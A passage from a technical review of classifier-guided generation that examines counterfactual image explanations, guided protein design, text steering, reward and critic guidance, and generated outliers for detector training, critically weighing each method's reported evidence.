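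| Explained classifier | Own label, with projection | Judges, with projection | Own label, without | Judges, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| Noise-trained classifier | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| Untrained network | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

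Without the projection, the ordinary classifiers mostly produced adversarial examples, and noise training did not prevent this. The judges accepted many more images when the projection was used, though often fewer than half.

The last row shows that some of that improvement came from the helper. The untrained network has random weights, so its gradient contains no information about leopards, yet the judges gave up to 23% of its images the target label, which Väth and colleagues attribute to the helper. The 23% was with AlexNet as the judge, and with that same judge the projection raised ConvNeXt's share from 6% to 36%. Much of what looks like ConvNeXt's explanation could therefore come from the helper.

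They recommend discarding any image that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This would remove all the untrained network's images, but it can't separate the two contributions in an image that ConvNeXt accepts. Showing the helper's own counterfactual beside each explanation would be a simple additional control.

Väth and colleagues also argue that low agreement among the judges shouldn't count against the method. If a classifier changes its label without a real change of class, they say, users learn that it relies on irrelevant features and that they should trust it less. This is a reasonable warning about the classifier, but it doesn't show which visible features the classifier uses, which was the purpose of the counterfactual.

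The same experiments support using the clean-image estimate. When Väth and colleagues gave the classifiers the noisy sample instead, ConvNeXt's success rate on its own label fell from 95% to 37%, and Swin's fell from 90% to 35%. The success rates of the adversarially trained and noise-trained classifiers hardly changed.

Later methods are meant to work without an adversarially trained helper network. *DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of scanned documents, compares the classifier's gradient with the implicit gradient from classifier-free guidance, one image patch at a time. Where the angle between them is too large, it sets the classifier's gradient to zero. This filter only removes parts of the gradient, so it doesn't add another network's features as the cone projection does. The diffusion model still determines which parts are kept. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradient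 to choose which regions may change. According to the survey of earlier work in *FiRe* (2026), ACE starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to turn the perturbation into a more meaningful change.

### Searching through the inputs of an image generator

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) adjusts the starting noise and text inputs of a DDIM sampler and leaves the sampling steps unchanged. It runs Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to the end and applies the classifier to the finished image. It then sends the gradient back through all the sampling steps, adjusts the inputs and runs the model again. To save memory, it recomputes intermediate results as needed instead of storing them.

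The classifier's gradient never changes the pixels directly. This restricts adversarial patterns without an adversarially trained classifier, as in Nguyen and colleagues' search through the codes of an image generator. A generator may still be able to produce some of these patterns.

To make a counterfactual of a photograph, DiG-IN first finds inputs that reproduce it. It then writes a caption and replaces the class name, so that "a dog at the beach" becomes "a cat at the beach". The optimisation raises the classifier's probability for "cat" and penalises changes to the background. In a user study, participants preferred these images to those of the 2022 method in 59.5% of answers, preferred the older images in 18.1%, and rated them equal in the rest. People called 76.0% of the new images realistic, compared with 40.4% of the older ones.

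That study measured the quality of the pictures, not whether they explain the classifier correctly. The word "cat" already makes Stable Diffusion add features it associates with cats before the classifier has any influence. Augustin and colleagues note that with the edited caption alone, the classifier often still gives the target class a low score and the picture changes more than necessary, so the optimisation does contribute something. But a person can't tell from the final picture which of its cat features mattered to the classifier.

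Their search for classifier errors has a much better check. They looked for pictures that one classifier confidently assigns to a class and another does not. The two classifiers were CLIP, which compares an image with the text of each class name, and a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The search produced waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges it labelled "steel arch bridge", and spoons on wooden tables it labelled "wooden spoon".

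Augustin and colleagues then looked for real photographs of the same things in LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web. CLIP made the same mistakes on the examples they show, with confidence of at least 94% for all three classes. These photographs were unaltered, so adversarial patterns can't explain the errors, which are real weaknesses. The selected examples don't show how common the errors are, but CLIP labels 14% of the viaduct photographs in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge".

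DiG-IN can also raise the activation of a single neuron. Earlier research on one ResNet-50 had found a neuron that supports the label "fiddler crab" but responds to the background. On one photograph of a crab, an attack on the pixels raised the neuron's activation from 2.24 to 9.76, but it produced mostly artificial patterns and reduced the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" to zero. DiG-IN raised the activation only to 5.74, but it did so by adding sand, and the confidence rose from 93% to 99%. Removing the sand reduced the confidence to 4%. Although the pixel attack raised the activation more, its result was much less informative about what the neuron responds to in real photographs.

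### Designing proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a sequence of letters from an alphabet of 20. Protein engineers look for sequences that bind a metal, glow or speed up a reaction, and they can test only hundreds or thousands of candidates in each round. A generative model trained on natural proteins generates plausible sequences, and a property predictor trained on the test results steers it. Chemists also use classifier guidance for small molecules, as *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* mentions.

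A sampler can't move a letter slightly along a gradient. In the discrete models that Xiong and colleagues guide, the sequence starts out hidden and the sampler fills in one position after another. Bayes' rule then changes the rate of each possible step from a sequence $x$ to a sequence $x'$:

$$r(x\to x'\mid y)=r(x\to x')\,\frac{p(y\mid x')}{p(y\mid x)} .$$

If filling in a certain letter doubles the predicted probability of the desired property, the sampler takes that step at twice the usual rate.

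For a completely hidden protein of 119 positions, there are $119\times20=2{,}380$ possible next steps, and the exact method needs a prediction for each. A faster version writes the letters as zeros and ones and approximates all the ratios from one input gradient:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x')}{p(y\mid x)}\approx(x'-x)^\top\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x).$$

The exact method uses only the predictor's probabilities, so misleading slopes in an otherwise accurate classifier don't affect it. The approximation uses those slopes, which can be misleading because the predictor isn't trained on inputs between two letters and nothing in its loss directly controls the slope there. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless report that the approximation, which is faster, often matches the exact method. They used it in most of their experiments and switched to the exact method when it was not good enough.

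One of those harder tasks was to make a protein bind lead more strongly and zinc less strongly, for a sensor that detects lead in water. Binding to the two metals usually rises together. Xiong and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each metal on 1,098 measured variants. Of the sequences generated with guidance from these predictors, 75% reached the target region, which lay beyond the best combinations in the data. When 1,000 sequences were generated without guidance and the best 100 kept, 16% of those reached it. A fine-tuned model produced sequences close to its training examples.

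A computer model, which Xiong and colleagues call an oracle, evaluated these sequences. An oracle trained on more measurements than the guiding predictor is more reliable than that predictor, but the two can still make the same errors, particularly on sequences unlike any measured in a laboratory. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) lists laboratory measurements of stability, binding and function among the most meaningful checks, along with predictions of the protein's structure.

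Xiong and colleagues did carry out a laboratory test, on an enzyme that edits single letters of DNA. They generated 2,000 variants with two unguided models and measured their activity in bacteria, where successful editing restores resistance to an antibiotic. They trained a classifier on the results, used it to guide both models, and tested 2,000 new sequences. This one guided round gave a higher editing efficiency than seven rounds of directed evolution had reached earlier. (Directed evolution repeatedly mutates a protein and keeps the best variants.)

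This is the strongest evidence that guided sequences have the desired property, because the bacteria's survival doesn't depend on the predictor. The comparison with directed evolution is less fair, because Xiong and colleagues changed only a region of 86 amino acids, chosen partly because earlier studies suggested that useful mutations lay there. To limit other help from past work, they removed engineered versions of the enzyme from the training data of one of the two models.

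In *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization*, Yang, Chu and colleagues (2025) tested guidance with only 200 labelled sequences. They used an enzyme in which 15 positions could change and a fluorescent protein in which all 119 could. Guided diffusion models produced better sequences than a language model fine-tuned on the same labels, though the sequences were somewhat less varied. Guidance took minutes per experiment, and the main setting to choose was its strength. But the best strength varied, and a laboratory starting a new project wouldn't know it beforehand.

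Yang and colleagues also simulated projects with several rounds. In each round they trained ten predictors, used a randomly chosen one to guide each new sequence, and added the oracle's scores for 100 sequences to the training data. This method found better sequences than using a single predictor. The researchers suggest that using ten predictors explores more of the possible sequences. Another likely benefit is that an error in one predictor can affect only some of the samples. The new scores can also correct that error in the next round, much as adversarial training corrects a classifier with images that fooled it. All the scores came from an oracle, and Yang and colleagues advise readers to compare the methods with each other instead of relying on the absolute values.

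### Steering text

Text poses the same difficulty as proteins, because a word can't change by a small amount. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by applying the gradient to a language model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes from the text so far. Before each new word, a small classifier estimates how well the text fits a topic or sentiment. The method shifts the activations along the gradient of that estimate, and the language model then chooses the next word from the shifted activations.

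Following this gradient alone can produce repetitive or meaningless text that the classifier still rates highly. The method therefore penalises the KL divergence between the shifted and original next-word predictions. It also combines the two sets of predictions before choosing a word, so that a word to which the original model gives a very low probability stays unlikely. These safeguards have the same purpose as the score in a diffusion model.

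NOS, a protein method that Yang and colleagues tested, works similarly. It trains the predictor on the model's internal representation of a sequence and moves that representation towards higher predicted values, with a term for stability. NOS steered less strongly than the methods that work on the letters themselves, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have helped.

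Developers now usually control language models by fine-tuning them on examples or human preferences. Fine-tuning takes more computation at first, but the model can then generate text without computing an extra gradient for every word. Classifier guidance still has an advantage when the property being controlled changes often or there are too few labels for fine-tuning.

### Learned rewards and critics

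Reward models predict how highly people would rate an output, and a sampler can follow their gradient just as it follows a classifier's. If it follows the gradient too far, the predicted reward keeps rising while the outputs get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, and it is the same failure as following an adversarial gradient, with a score in place of a label. The flaw can be plainly visible, as a sampler guided by HPSv2 or ImageReward could raise its score by oversaturating every picture.

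One alternative is sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many samples together and repeatedly replaces those with low predicted rewards with copies of those with high ones. It doesn't need the reward model's gradient, so it can't add a pattern that the generative model didn't produce. It can still select samples that the reward model scores too highly, and this risk grows with the number of samples.

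A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as a robot, learns by trial and error while a network called a critic predicts the total future reward of each possible action. In *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) generate actions with a diffusion model and steer it along the critic's gradient. The critic is often wrong early in training, and its overestimates do the most harm because the gradient leads towards them.

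The method has several safeguards. Each critic predicts a range of possible rewards, and the method discards the highest predictions before averaging the rest. It guides only the last denoising steps, when the estimate of the finished action is more reliable, and it applies the spherical constraint described earlier. It uses the guided actions only to train the diffusion model. When the robot acts, it uses the model without guidance, and the method then uses the rewards the robot receives to correct the critics.

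Guiding only at the end would work poorly for images, because late gradients tend to add faint patterns to a finished picture. But an action in these simulations has at most 17 numbers, so small changes to each can't add up to a large effect as they can across an image's 150,528 pixel values. This leaves much less room for adversarial changes.

The simulator's reward is an independent check because it doesn't come from the critic. Ding and colleagues compared ten methods on five simulated walking and running tasks, with a million steps of experience and five runs each. Their own method had the highest average on all five. On HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged runner, its best score was 14,369, compared with 11,386 for the next method. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, performance fell when they removed the guidance, replaced the spherical constraint with a plain gradient step,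 or kept the critic's highest predictions.

They also trained a real robot arm to put a peg into a hole. It succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 13 of 20 for a standard method. That difference could easily be chance, so the simulations are much better evidence.

### Generating outliers to train a detector

An image classifier trained on 100 kinds of object will give one of its 100 labels to any picture, even one of something else. A detector for such outliers learns better if it sees examples during training, but collecting suitable ones by hand is slow. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates them by steering Stable Diffusion away from what a ready-made classifier recognises.

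They start with a prompt for a known class, such as "hen", and use two gradients. One raises the classifier's energy,

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k\exp(l_k(x)),$$

which is usually low for familiar images. The other moves the image's features away from those of the training photographs. Both apply to the clean-image estimate. Gao and colleagues combine images made at 25 different settings, because outliers that are too close to real hens blur the distinction and very distant ones are too easy to detect. The resulting birds often have distorted combs, feathers or claws.

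Unlike the gradient used in ordinary guidance, the energy gradient can change without affecting the cross-entropy loss, as can the gradient of a single logit. It could therefore point towards faint static, and the detector would then learn to reject good pictures of hens with a little static in them. Starting from a class prompt and using features as well as energy reduces the risk, but only a test on real images can show whether the outliers are useful.

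Gao and colleagues tested the detector on four collections of real photographs that don't belong to the 100 classes. They set it to accept 95% of familiar images and measured how many outliers it wrongly accepted:

| Detector | Outliers wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Original classifier, using energy | 48.7% |
| Trained on outliers from the energy gradient | 32.2% |
| Trained on outliers from the feature gradient | 32.9% |
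| Trained on both kinds | 30.8% |
| Trained on both kinds, with a new detection score | 17.7% |

The generated images account for about 18 points of the improvement and the new score for another 13. The best earlier method that generates outliers accepted 33.9%, a difference of 16 points between the complete systems. Because the new score accounts for about 13 points, the improvement from better images is probably closer to 3 points than to 16.

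The new score combines energy with distance in feature space, and sets their weights by comparing the whole test collection with familiar images. That comparison gives it an advantage that may not exist in practice, because a detector might receive only one photograph at a time. The generated outliers lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar images only slightly, from 87.6% to 87.2%.
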